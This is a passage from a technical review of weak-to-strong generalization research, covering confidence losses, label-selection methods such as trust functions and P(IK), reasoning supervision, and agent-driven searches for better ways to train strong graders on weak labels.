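target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the weak model gives a statement a 0.7 probability of being true, while the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. Plain training pulls the student's estimate up towards 0.7. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so training instead lowers the student's estimate slightly. The researchers raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, which gave the student some time to learn the task from the labels first.

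With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the best cases, a student was correct more often than it agreed with its supervisor. By the formula above, that happens only if the student overrides more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

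For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training. Because about half of the correct answers in each dataset were "yes", the method also set the rounding threshold so that half of the student's answers in each batch counted as "yes". That is impractical for tasks with many possible answers. The confidence loss can reinforce confident mistakes as well as confident knowledge. If a strong grader has a misconception that its weak supervisor lacks, the loss makes the correct label less likely to fix it.

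### Mistakes that are easy or impossible to copy

The researchers then tested how much the type of mistake matters. They took a language model's internal features for a set of science questions, then trained simple supervisors on some of the features and a student on all the features. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor almost exactly, and it was only a little more accurate than the supervisor. When the labels were just as accurate but the mistakes were random, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

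The researchers also added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. A student trained on these labels was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. It had filtered out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones, as the theories predict.

Real language datasets gave similar results. The researchers made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but with mistakes on different questions, such as the longest ones, the shortest ones, or the ones on which a well-trained strong model was least confident. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned mistakes on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes. These results support Li and Cai's argument that a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine its value to a student.

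In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt stating the weak model's label and asking the student what it thought. The student could then fit its training labels perfectly by repeating the label in the prompt. Average PGR was 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. A developer who fine-tunes a grader on a weak model's verdicts should therefore keep those verdicts out of the training prompts, or the grader may learn only to repeat them.

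### Replications with open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. On four of its 25 datasets, all the models were nearly perfect. On the other 21, the student always did better than its supervisor, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or private data.

Attempts to improve on plain training mostly failed. In one, the researchers used the trained student to relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. They also tried training on labels from simple classifiers fitted to the student's activations, and training only on examples where the student was unsure, but neither reliably helped.

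The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), probably because it did much worse on some of the others. This is consistent with the original result, where the confidence loss also had little effect for models of about this size. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. It also warns that the negative results may not apply to larger models.

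Goel and colleagues used 12 pairs of newer open models on 15 of the original tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. They argue that a student that starts at 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is only 70% accurate because the two models have different knowledge. The supervisor has already been trained on true labels for the task, so its labels can give the student new knowledge as well as bring out knowledge it already has.

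### Training on a weak model's reasoning

On reasoning tasks, students usually learn from whole worked solutions, and plain fine-tuning on these has had mixed results. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on solutions by the much smaller Gemma 2B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the student scored 10.0% and its supervisor 11.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student scored 29.0% and its supervisor 25.2%. But the same strong model scored 56.5% on GSM8K without fine-tuning when its prompt contained four of the weak model's solutions, so plain fine-tuning had evidently suppressed an ability the model already had.

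A newer pair of models showed almost no gain. On OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems, Llama 3 8B scored 11.8%, and Llama 3 70B scored 12.5% after training on the 8B model's solutions, a difference of two questions out of 313. The score rose to 15.7% when the researchers trained first on solutions whose answers both models agreed on, and then used the weak model's probable mistakes as examples of what to avoid. *SwS* (2025) reports a similar benefit from selection. Its Qwen2.5 7B student improved with a generally weaker teacher after the researchers removed problems on which the two consistently disagreed.

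Training on final answers without working may be worse still. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), students trained on bare answers to GSM8K and MATH problems did worse than their teachers. But the teacher was right only 14.6% of the time when it answered directly, compared with 74.8% when it wrote out its reasoning, so label quality may explain much of the difference.

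In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) got much better results with teachers that had been trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length. They trained students on all of a teacher's solutions to MATH problems, only those with correct final answers, or only those with wrong ones. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and science questions.

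| Student and teacher (Qwen2.5 models) | Teacher | Student before training | After all solutions | After correct ones only | After wrong ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math 7B, taught by 1.5B | 30.9% | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14B, taught by 7B | 50.5% | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 32B, taught by 14B | 54.7% | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Every student improved greatly after training, even when all the solutions it learned from ended in a wrong answer. Such solutions can still contain many sound steps and show the student how to work through a problem. In one example, the student's answer grew from 307 tokens to 984 after training, and it kept the teacher's structure but corrected the teacher's arithmetic. The teacher's reasoning style mattered more than its model size. On MATH, the 7B student scored 71.2% after learning from the 1.5B reasoning model and 67.2%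 after learning from a 32B model without reasoning training.

Part of the gain probably comes from learning to give a usable answer. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, the untrained 7B student scored 14.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on wrong solutions raised its score to 35.9%, slightly higher than the 33.3% it reached after training on correct ones. A model that already reasons well and answers in the right format would gain less from this training, so these results may not carry over to current frontier models.

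Bad solutions could still make a student worse. When the 7B student trained on all the solutions of a 0.5B teacher, its score on MATH fell from 60.2% to 52.0%. The study's version of PGR, which uses a student trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling, was still 0.41 because the teacher scored only 32.2%. Training on only the correct solutions raised the student's score to 69.2%, but selecting them requires knowing the true answers. The 14B student trained on all its teacher's solutions did not beat the teacher on average.

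Failed attempts can also help train agents. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained strong agents on weak agents' action sequences, including failed ones. They arranged the sequences in trees and used a search procedure to optimise the strong agent. They report substantial gains on several kinds of task.

None of these reasoning studies trained a grader. They suggest that a strong grader could learn more from a weak grader's written explanation than from its verdict alone, but an explanation could also make a systematic error easier to learn. An experiment could train one copy of a student on verdicts alone and another on verdicts with explanations, then compare how many of the supervisor's errors each copy repeats.

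### Whether the setups flatter weak supervision

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their students may already have learned the tasks in pretraining, and some of their results fit this explanation. On many of the tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

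The researchers replied with an experiment on two image models pretrained on images alone, without class labels. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and then trained linear classifiers on the two newer models' features.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
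| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

This shows that a student can beat its supervisor without having seen examples of the task in pretraining. But the kind of object in a photograph is an obvious feature for an image model to learn. It may be much harder to tell from a language model's features whether a piece of research is sound or code has a hidden flaw.

Later work confirms how much the gains depend on pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded. Success also correlated with how clearly the model represented concepts as directions in its activations. In the paper's mathematical model, pretraining puts the student close enough to the truth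 for weak labels to pull it closer, until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. These results don't settle the dispute over whether the student needs to have seen the task itself or only to have learned good general features.

Burns and colleagues also acknowledge that a student may copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's. Their tests with easily copied mistakes were a first attempt to measure this risk. In the most extreme of those tests, the confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average PGR was close to zero. The researchers propose checking the results with human supervisors who are much less able than the model, such as schoolchildren.

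Human supervisors also probably make most of their mistakes on hard problems, and a separate chess experiment suggests that good labels on easy problems would not make up for this. Models fine-tuned on easy puzzles with correct labels improved on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning.

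## Methods that decide which weak labels to trust

To keep a student from learning its supervisor's systematic mistakes, a developer can discard doubtful labels before training, give them less weight or replace them. In the best results so far, students trained on selected weak labels do about as well as students trained on the same number of true labels. But selection tends to remove hard items, and nearly every method uses true labels at some stage.

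### The weak model's own confidence

The easiest way to judge whether a label is reliable is to check how confident the weak model is in it. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tested this on human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. They trained a small annotator, OPT 125M or Qwen2.5 0.5B, on 30% of the human choices. The annotator scores both responses and picks the higher-scoring one, and a larger gap between the scores means more confidence. They then used it to label the remaining pairs, and trained a larger chatbot from the same family on either all of these labels or only the most confident ones.

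The table shows how often a separate reward model rated the chatbot's response higher after this training than before. Each figure is an average over three versions of the data.

| Student | Most confident 30% | Most confident 50% | All weak labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 70.0% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9% | 64.0% | 60.8% | 60.4% |

Both students did best when trained on the fewest labels. Even with all the weak labels, they did slightly better than with human labels. The annotators agreed with people on only 63–69% of pairs, so human choices are probably noisy too. Pairs with a large gap in scores may also be those in which one response is plainly better, so part of the gain may come from clearer comparisons rather than more accurate labels. Training on human labels for the same 30% of pairs would distinguish between these two explanations.

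Discarding labels below a cut-off wastes data, and the best cut-off varies between data sets. Afzali and colleagues instead keep every label and multiply its training loss by 2q − 1, where q is the annotator's estimated probability that its choice is right. A label with q = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with q = 0.55 gets 0.1. Across both students, weighting averaged 72.3%, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the top 30% of labels.

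That advantage may not be real, because the study's baselines differ between experiments. For the OPT student on the combined data, human labels gave 64.4% in the filtering experiment and 71.5% in the one that reports the weighted result. Filtering beat its baseline by 3.3 points, while weighting fell 1.6 points short of its baseline. Each figure comes from a single run.

When a task has a definite answer, a developer can measure a weak model's confidence by sampling several solutions and checking how often they agree. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* had Llama 3 8B write ten solutions to each maths problem and used the share that reached the most common answer as its confidence. Llama 3 70B scored 75.2% on GSM8K after training on all the weak solutions and 80.3% after training only on those with high agreement, which is about what it scored with true labels.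 For a DeepSeek student with 67 billion parameters, the same filter raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.1%.

Selecting labels by confidence has worked poorly in other tests. *Trust Functions* includes a baseline that keeps the answers to which the weak model gave the highest probability. On multiple-choice questions, this baseline scored within 0.4 points of random selection for all eight students. On competition problems, training Llama 3.1 8B on Gemma 3 1B's most confident solutions left it 4.4 points worse than with no training.

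The annotators' confidence in the preference study may have been more useful because they had learned it from human choices. Confidence also can't reveal a mistake that the weak model makes consistently. For example, a weak grader that marks every solution with an unusual method as wrong may have high confidence in those verdicts, and it would repeat them if sampled ten times.

### The strong model's knowledge of what it knows

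Whether a strong model needs the weak label also depends partly on its confidence in its own answer. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues uses that confidence without checking it, while Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a classifier to check it first in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

The strong model, Qwen 14B, answers questions from ARC, a set of science exam questions with known answers. The researchers mark each question "I know" if the answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong, then fine-tune the model to predict these marks. The fine-tuned model outputs P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer. On the target task, which has only weak labels, the training label is the model's own answer if P(IK) is above 0.8 and the weak label otherwise.

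Before training on a weak label, the method smooths it towards the labels of similar questions:

smoothed label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of other questions' labels

The average gives more weight to questions that the strong model represents in a similar way, and it includes questions that the strong model answered itself. If the weak model gives a statement a 60% chance of being true and the weighted average is 20%, the smoothed label is 56%. Smoothing is designed to have a small effect. With these settings, it can reverse a label only if the weak model's probability was between about 44% and 56%.

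The researchers compared the method with plain training, the confidence loss and four other loss functions that discount weak labels. All the tasks have yes/no answers.

| Weak model and task | Weak model | Plain training | Confidence loss | Best other loss | Selective method | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
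| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method scored highest every time, but its lead over the best alternative ranged from less than 0.1 to 2.4 points. With GPT-2 as supervisor on BoolQ, a set of reading questions, it closed only 15% of the gap.

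Some of the improvement comes from the extra true labels, which the other methods didn't have. With Qwen 1.8B as supervisor, Lang and colleagues also trained a student on the ARC marks but had it learn from every weak label unchanged. That student scored 90.0% on SciQ, 82.6% on BoolQ and 82.3% on CosmosQA. At least two thirds of the gain over plain training on SciQ and BoolQ, and about a third on CosmosQA, therefore required no selection of labels.

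The fixed cut-off of 0.8 also departs from the Bayesian rule, under which a model should prefer whichever source is more accurate on the item. GPT-2's labels on BoolQ are 65% accurate. If P(IK) is calibrated, the strong model's answer to a question with a P(IK) of 0.75 is more likely to be right than GPT-2's label, but the method replaces it with that label. With a supervisor that is 84% accurate, a cut-off of 0.8 could be slightly too low. A developer could set the cut-off using an estimate of the weak model's accuracy on the uncertain questions.

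How well P(IK) transfers to new tasks matters more. The researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained only on ARC scored 89% on SciQ, 79% on BoolQ and 80% on CosmosQA. It scored 64% on Winogrande, a harder set of commonsense questions, and 48% on GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing. Classifiers trained on those two tasks scored 73% and 69% on them, so predicting whether the model knows the answer also seems to be harder there. A strong model that judged itself this badly on a new task would choose almost at random between its own answers and the weak labels.

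### A separate estimator

*Trust Functions* uses a small separate network to give each weak label a trust score from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the label is correct. The network takes the weak model's internal activations as input, because these can contain signs that an answer is wrong even when the model's stated probability does not.

The researchers train the network on the weak model's answers to questions with known answers, each marked right or wrong. The network learns to predict the mark from the activation vector in the weak model's last layer at the final token of each answer. It then scores the weak labels on a new data set, and the student trains on the highest-scoring ones. This adds little computation because the weak model already produces these activations when it writes the label.

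On chess puzzles, the network's AUROC was 96% with activations from the end of the answer and 74% with activations from the end of the question, before the weak model had answered. The network therefore doesn't only recognise easy puzzles. Its AUROC rose from 76% with 100 labelled training puzzles to 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000.

The table shows some of the results. The last three columns use equal numbers of training examples within each row.

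| Task | Weak model and student | Weak model | Student before training | Random weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice sets | Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| AIME maths | Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| MATH | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
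| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo 2 1B, OLMo 2 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The filter nearly matched true labels in the first three rows and beat them in the fourth, but fell 13 points short in the last. The filter mattered most on MATH, where random weak labels made the student worse. In the first two rows, random weak labels gave most of the gain. The chess students started at 0% because they often failed to write a valid move, so even bad labels could teach them the format.

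In the fourth row, the choice of puzzles explains most of the gain over true labels. When the researchers kept the puzzles the filter had selected but replaced the weak model's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, about the same as before. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but a random sample with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%. A chess engine also often rated the weak model's supposedly wrong moves higher than the official answers. So the filter seems to find instructive examples as well as correct labels, and "as good as true labels" here means as good as true labels on unfiltered puzzles.

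The same filter can also work in a chain of models. Qwen3 0.6B teaches a slightly larger model, which becomes the next teacher, and so on up to the 14B model. The final student scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly and 46.1% when the 8B model did. A chain without filtering reached 39.1%. Each new teacher has its own activations, so it needs its own trust function. This is practical in chess because solved puzzles are so plentiful.

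The method uses true labels in several other places. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained the trust function on about 100,000 labelled questions in MMLU. They also counted the weak model's correct answers on the target questions to decide how many labels to keep. In chess, they had to train the teachers on 10,000 solved puzzles before the teachers could supply usable moves.

A developer who doesn't know how many labels to keep could check a small sample instead. For the labels above a given trust score, the study adds a safety margin to the error rate in the sample:

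upper limit on error rate = observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of checked labels above that score and δ the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. On 3,000 checked puzzles with δ = 0.1, the chosen score kept about 474. The margin is then 4.9 points, so at most about 5% of them could be wrong if the limit was to stay under 10%. The limit held on new puzzles. But the researchers had tried thousands of possible scores, and with the stricter margin that this requires, none of them qualified.

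A trust function works much better on data in a familiar format. One trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 56%. The one trained on MMLU averaged 92% on the five target sets with Qwen3 0.6B, with scores from 76% on questions about social situations to nearly 100% on ARC and OpenBookQA. The near-perfect scores may overstate how well it transfers, because MMLU's auxiliary training set includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. The function may therefore have seen the correct answers to some of the questions it later scored.

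### Agreement among supervisors and among similar items

A developer with several weak supervisors can also treat their agreement as a sign that a label is reliable. *Trust Functions* tested the simplest version, which keeps only the items on which two weak models agree. Compared with random selection, this raised the accuracy of the two larger OLMo students by 1.6 and 2.0 points and lowered that of the three largest Qwen students by about 1 point. Mixed results are expected if the two weak models share errors.

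In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) combine agreement on an item with agreement on similar items. They train a process reward model, a grader that scores each step of a written argument instead of only its conclusion. Each argument ends in a prediction of whether switching off one gene changes the activity of another in a given type of cell. Experts would otherwise have to label millions of steps, so six automatic supervisors label them.

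Three of the supervisors are copies of Qwen3 32B that judge each step, each copy using different background information. The other three are smaller Qwen models that continue the argument from that step several times and pass the step if at least half of the continuations reach the right conclusion. A majority vote of all six gives the training label.

Each step then gets two reliability scores. Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the six verdicts, counting "right" as 1 and "wrong" as 0. It is 1 if all six agree, 0.86 if they split five to one and 0.75 if they split evenly. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps, which the researchers find by comparing numerical representations of the text and, in some versions, of the genes involved. They then sort the steps into four groups by whether each score is high or low.

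The neighbourhood score measures whether the supervisors agree about a step's neighbours, not whether those neighbours have the same label as the step. A step marked "right" would still score highly if all six supervisors marked its twenty neighbours "wrong". The method builds on the theory of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, which requires neighbours to have the same true label.

To test the grader, Chan and colleagues had a model write eight arguments per question and kept the one the grader scored highest. On a cell type that the grader had not trained on, the F1 score was 64.0% when the grader was trained on all 351,000 arguments and about 64.5% when it was trained on 100,000 selected ones. A majority vote over the eight arguments, with no grader, gave 55.6%. The method for selecting the 100,000 arguments aims for equal numbers of steps from the four groups, so it deliberately includes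 doubtful labels.

In a separate test, the researchers trained only on labels for steps that scored highly on both measures, about 62% of all labels, and F1 stayed near 64%. Adding steps on which the supervisors disagreed but whose neighbours were clear raised F1 on the new cell type. Even adding the steps that scored low on both measures sometimes helped, perhaps because this group contains difficult steps as well as bad labels.

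Selection mostly reduced the amount of training data here and improved accuracy only slightly. When the arguments came from a different model, training on the selected sets gave lower accuracy (68.4% and 69.7%) than training on the full set (70.6%). Without expert labels, it is also unclear whether the supervisors' agreement indicates that a step is correct or merely useful. The supervision is also not weak in the usual sense, because the largest supervisor has 32 billion parameters while the grader has 4 billion, and all six supervisors use the true conclusion when they judge a step.

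### Hard items are the first to go

A filter that keeps reliable labels will mostly keep easy items, since those are the ones a weak model gets right. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, raising the required agreement between the ten solutions lowered the average difficulty of the remaining problems from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. It also changed the mix of topics, reducing counting and probability from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%. The student's accuracy first rose and then fell as the filter became stricter.

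The trust function for Qwen3 1.7B had the same bias on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-style problems. It kept 71% of the problems in the easiest band but only 51 (about 3%) of the 1,847 hard problems, those with a difficulty of 4 or more. About 10 of those 51 problems had correct labels.

This is a serious weakness for supervising a strong grader on work that people find hard. Correct labels on easy items may not help with hard ones, as in the chess experiment by Burns and colleagues.

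*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* proposes having the strong student model answer the problems that filtering discards. The student first trains on the weak model's solutions that passed the filter. It then writes several solutions to each discarded problem, and the researchers keep those with high agreement. Finally, they train a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets. The combined set is closer to the original set in difficulty and topics than the filtered set alone is.

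On GSM8K, with a threshold of 60% agreement, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 80.1% to 81.5%. Adding the student's solutions without filtering them lowered it to 78.8%, so the gain depended on the second filter. The DeepSeek student improved from 71.1% to 72.9%, and a further round brought it to 73.8%. On MATH, the second stage improved results by only three or four questions out of 500.

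In the extra round, the best agreement threshold was 100% for GSM8K and 30% for MATH. The researchers found these values by trying several and comparing the results, which a developer without true labels could not do. If the student has consistent misconceptions, this procedure also adds them to the training set as confident labels.

The selective method of Lang and colleagues and the weighting of Afzali and colleagues keep every item. But a hard item with a small weight has little influence on training, and an item that is too hard for both models still gets a poor label.

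### True labels from somewhere else

Selecting labels without any true ones is risky. Li and Cai constructed two scenarios that look the same without true labels. In one of them, any procedure that uses no true labels will be wrong at least half the time about whether a given student beats its supervisor.

The methods above get their true labels in different ways. The preference annotators learned from human choices on the same task. P(IK) and the trust functions learned from another task whose answers are known. The step grader needed the true conclusion of each argument. Its approach suits mathematics or laboratory results, where a conclusion can often be checked even if the reasoning is hard to follow, but it would not help to grade a research proposal.

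A developer who has true labels could also train the strong model on them directly. Afzali and colleagues found that using the human labels to train a weak annotator worked better at every split they tried. With 20% of the human labels, their method scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for direct training on all of them. Li and Cai prove that in some simple models, combining weak supervisors with a few true labels beats any method that uses the true labels alone. This requires that true labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task and that the supervisors together capture most of the right answer.

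*Trust Functions* doesn't compare its method with training a student directly on the labelled source questions, such as the 100,000 from MMLU, although the students it did train saw at most 2,000 examples per multiple-choice set. If direct training worked just as well, the filter would be unnecessary for these tasks.

For tasks that people can't check, the true labels would have to come from easier tasks, and the estimate of reliability would have to stay accurate on harder ones. The evidence that it would is weak so far, given P(IK)'s results on word problems and the trust function's results on the harder olympiad problems. Developers could see how far to rely on a filter if its accuracy were reported separately for each difficulty level, as the Omni-MATH figures allow.

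## Automated search for weak-to-strong methods on grading tasks

Researchers designed the selection methods described so far by hand. Wen and colleagues instead had AI agents propose, code and test ways of training a strong grader on a weak grader's labels. With one pair of small models, the agents closed almost the whole gap between weak and true labels. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, it made no measurable difference.

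### The tasks and the scores

The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. The three grading tasks were binary: which of two chat responses is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is right, and whether a program is right. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another that differed from it. For code, the strong model trained on easy to medium problems, and the second test set went up to very hard ones.

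Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, drawing labels from the strong model itself, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge. Their best PGR, the share of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels that a method closes, was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

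The comparison was uneven because the two researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours. Their score of 0.23 is therefore a benchmark for existing methods, not for what people could have devised with the same resources. The agents also had some human help, since each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

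### The EM posterior method

One of the agents' methods, EM posterior, had a PGR of 0.78. It applies Bayes' rule to each training label, with a prior based on the untrained strong model's own judgment. To get the prior, the method prompts that model to compare the two responses, using three prompts and both response orders, and averages the six resulting log-odds that response A is better.

The method also estimates how reliable the weak label is on each item. Let t be the probability that the weak model picks A when A is better, and f the probability that it picks A when B is better. The method predicts both rates from four features:

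- the weak model's confidence
- the strong model's average opinion
- how much that opinion varies between prompts
- whether the two models agree

It sets the formula's coefficients to the values that make the weak labels in the training data most probable. A label of A then adds log(t/f) to the log-odds that A is better.

This simplified example assumes that only the weak model's confidence c matters, that the model errs equally often in both directions, and that the fitted shift is 4 × (c − 0.5). In the table, the weak model picks A each time.

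| Pair | Strong model's prior for A | Weak model's confidence | Estimated accuracy of the label | Shift in log-odds | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% | 86% | 1.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 40% | 55% | 55% | 0.2 | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 86% | 1.8 | 24% |

The weak label changes the answer only for the first pair. For the second, the method estimates that the label is barely more accurate than chance, so the result stays close to the strong model's own prediction. A label with an estimated accuracy of 50% would have no influence. For the third pair, the label gets its full weight, but the strong model's confidence in B is too high for one label to overturn.

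The student trains on these new probabilities, after an adjustment that makes some sharper and others softer. Its predictions then replace the untrained model's, and the method re-estimates the error rates and recomputes the labels. It does this twice. If the student has learned enough from other pairs to give A only a 25% chance on the second pair, the same weak label now raises that to 29%. The finished student grades new items without any weak labels.

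Like the Dawid-Skene procedure, EM posterior estimates error rates by using its current best guesses in place of true labels. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) developed an earlier version in *Learning From Crowds* for radiologists who disagree about medical scans. Suppose the weak model is very confident on 200 pairs, and the current probabilities that A is better add up to 100 across them. If the probabilities on the pairs it labelled A add up to 86, the estimate of t is 86%. If its labels are unrelated to the current probabilities, t and f are equal and the labels have no effect. Raykar and colleagues gave each radiologist the same error rates on every scan, although they acknowledged that some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion. The agents' method lets the rates vary between items.

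Because this procedure evaluates the weak model against the strong model's predictions, it can prevent the strong model's systematic errors from being corrected, as the confidence loss can. Including agreement between the models as a feature may make this worse, because the strong model's prediction can then count twice. In Bayes' rule, t and f describe how likely a label is before anyone sees it, but whether the models agree depends on the label.

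Some reliance of this kind on the strong model is hard to avoid. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, point out that error rates generally cannot be identified without strong assumptions when they vary from item to item. Even knowing the rates may not be enough. When they gave a standard correction method the true rates on image data, accuracy still rose at first and then fell back to the level of training with no correction.

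That method trains a model's probability p so that, after allowing for the error rates, it predicts the noisy label. For the second pair in the table, the predicted probability of the label A is

0.55 × p + 0.45 × (1 − p)

which is highest when p is 1. A model that can memorise every training item will therefore become certain of A, even though the label is barely better than chance. EM posterior instead gives the student a target of 45% for that pair, so memorising the target should do less harm.

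### Methods that use weak labels less

Another of the agents' methods reached 0.93 while relying less on the weak labels. It searches the strong model's activations, without labels, for a direction that consistently separates the two responses in a pair. The direction doesn't show which side is better, so the method picks the side that agrees with most of the weak labels. The student then trains for one pass on the weak labels, mostly those that agree with the direction.

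Next, a random search adjusts the student's weights to make its answers more confident, and to make them more consistent when the two responses swap places. A student that gives a response a 90% chance of being better when it comes first should also give it 90% when it comes second. The final grade combines the grades of 16 students trained this way.

Confidence and consistency don't guarantee accuracy, though. A grader that always prefers the longer response would be confident and consistent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested prompting and probing methods on data with prominent features unrelated to the truth, and all of them did worse. Some also did worse when the data contained unequal numbers of right and wrong answers. The paper suggests that earlier evaluations were probably too optimistic because they used idealised data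 sets. Wen and colleagues balanced the right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty to remove an unwanted clue, but real grading work may not be balanced this way.

The agents also found methods for selecting labels. One method, which had a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the weak labels that best fit the strong model's representation of the text. A label fits well if, for example, similar pairs have the same label. This selection should remove random mistakes more reliably than systematic ones, such as a preference for long responses.

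### Transfer to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to maths and code to see whether they worked beyond chat. They retuned only the numerical settings.

| Method | PGR on chat | PGR on maths | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not specified | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

The best method's score on code was still twice the human baseline. The second method depends heavily on the strong model's unaided judgements, which are much less accurate on code than on maths. EM posterior also starts from unaided judgements, so it would probably perform poorly on any task where the strong model's judgements aren't useful before training.

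The trial with Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have run into this problem. The researchers applied EM posterior to data on which chat responses people found more helpful, using Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers explain that the base model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. If the strong model gives response A a 52% chance of being better on nearly every pair, its prior can hardly overturn a weak label or help identify which weak labels are wrong.

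They suspect that they failed to bring out what the model knew. They had asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B, and had not tried letting it reason first or scoring longer continuations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) makes this plausible. It fine-tuned pretrained models on labels the models had generated themselves, then used a reward model trained this way to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. A better way of asking might therefore have made the production trial succeed, but nobody appears to have published a second attempt.

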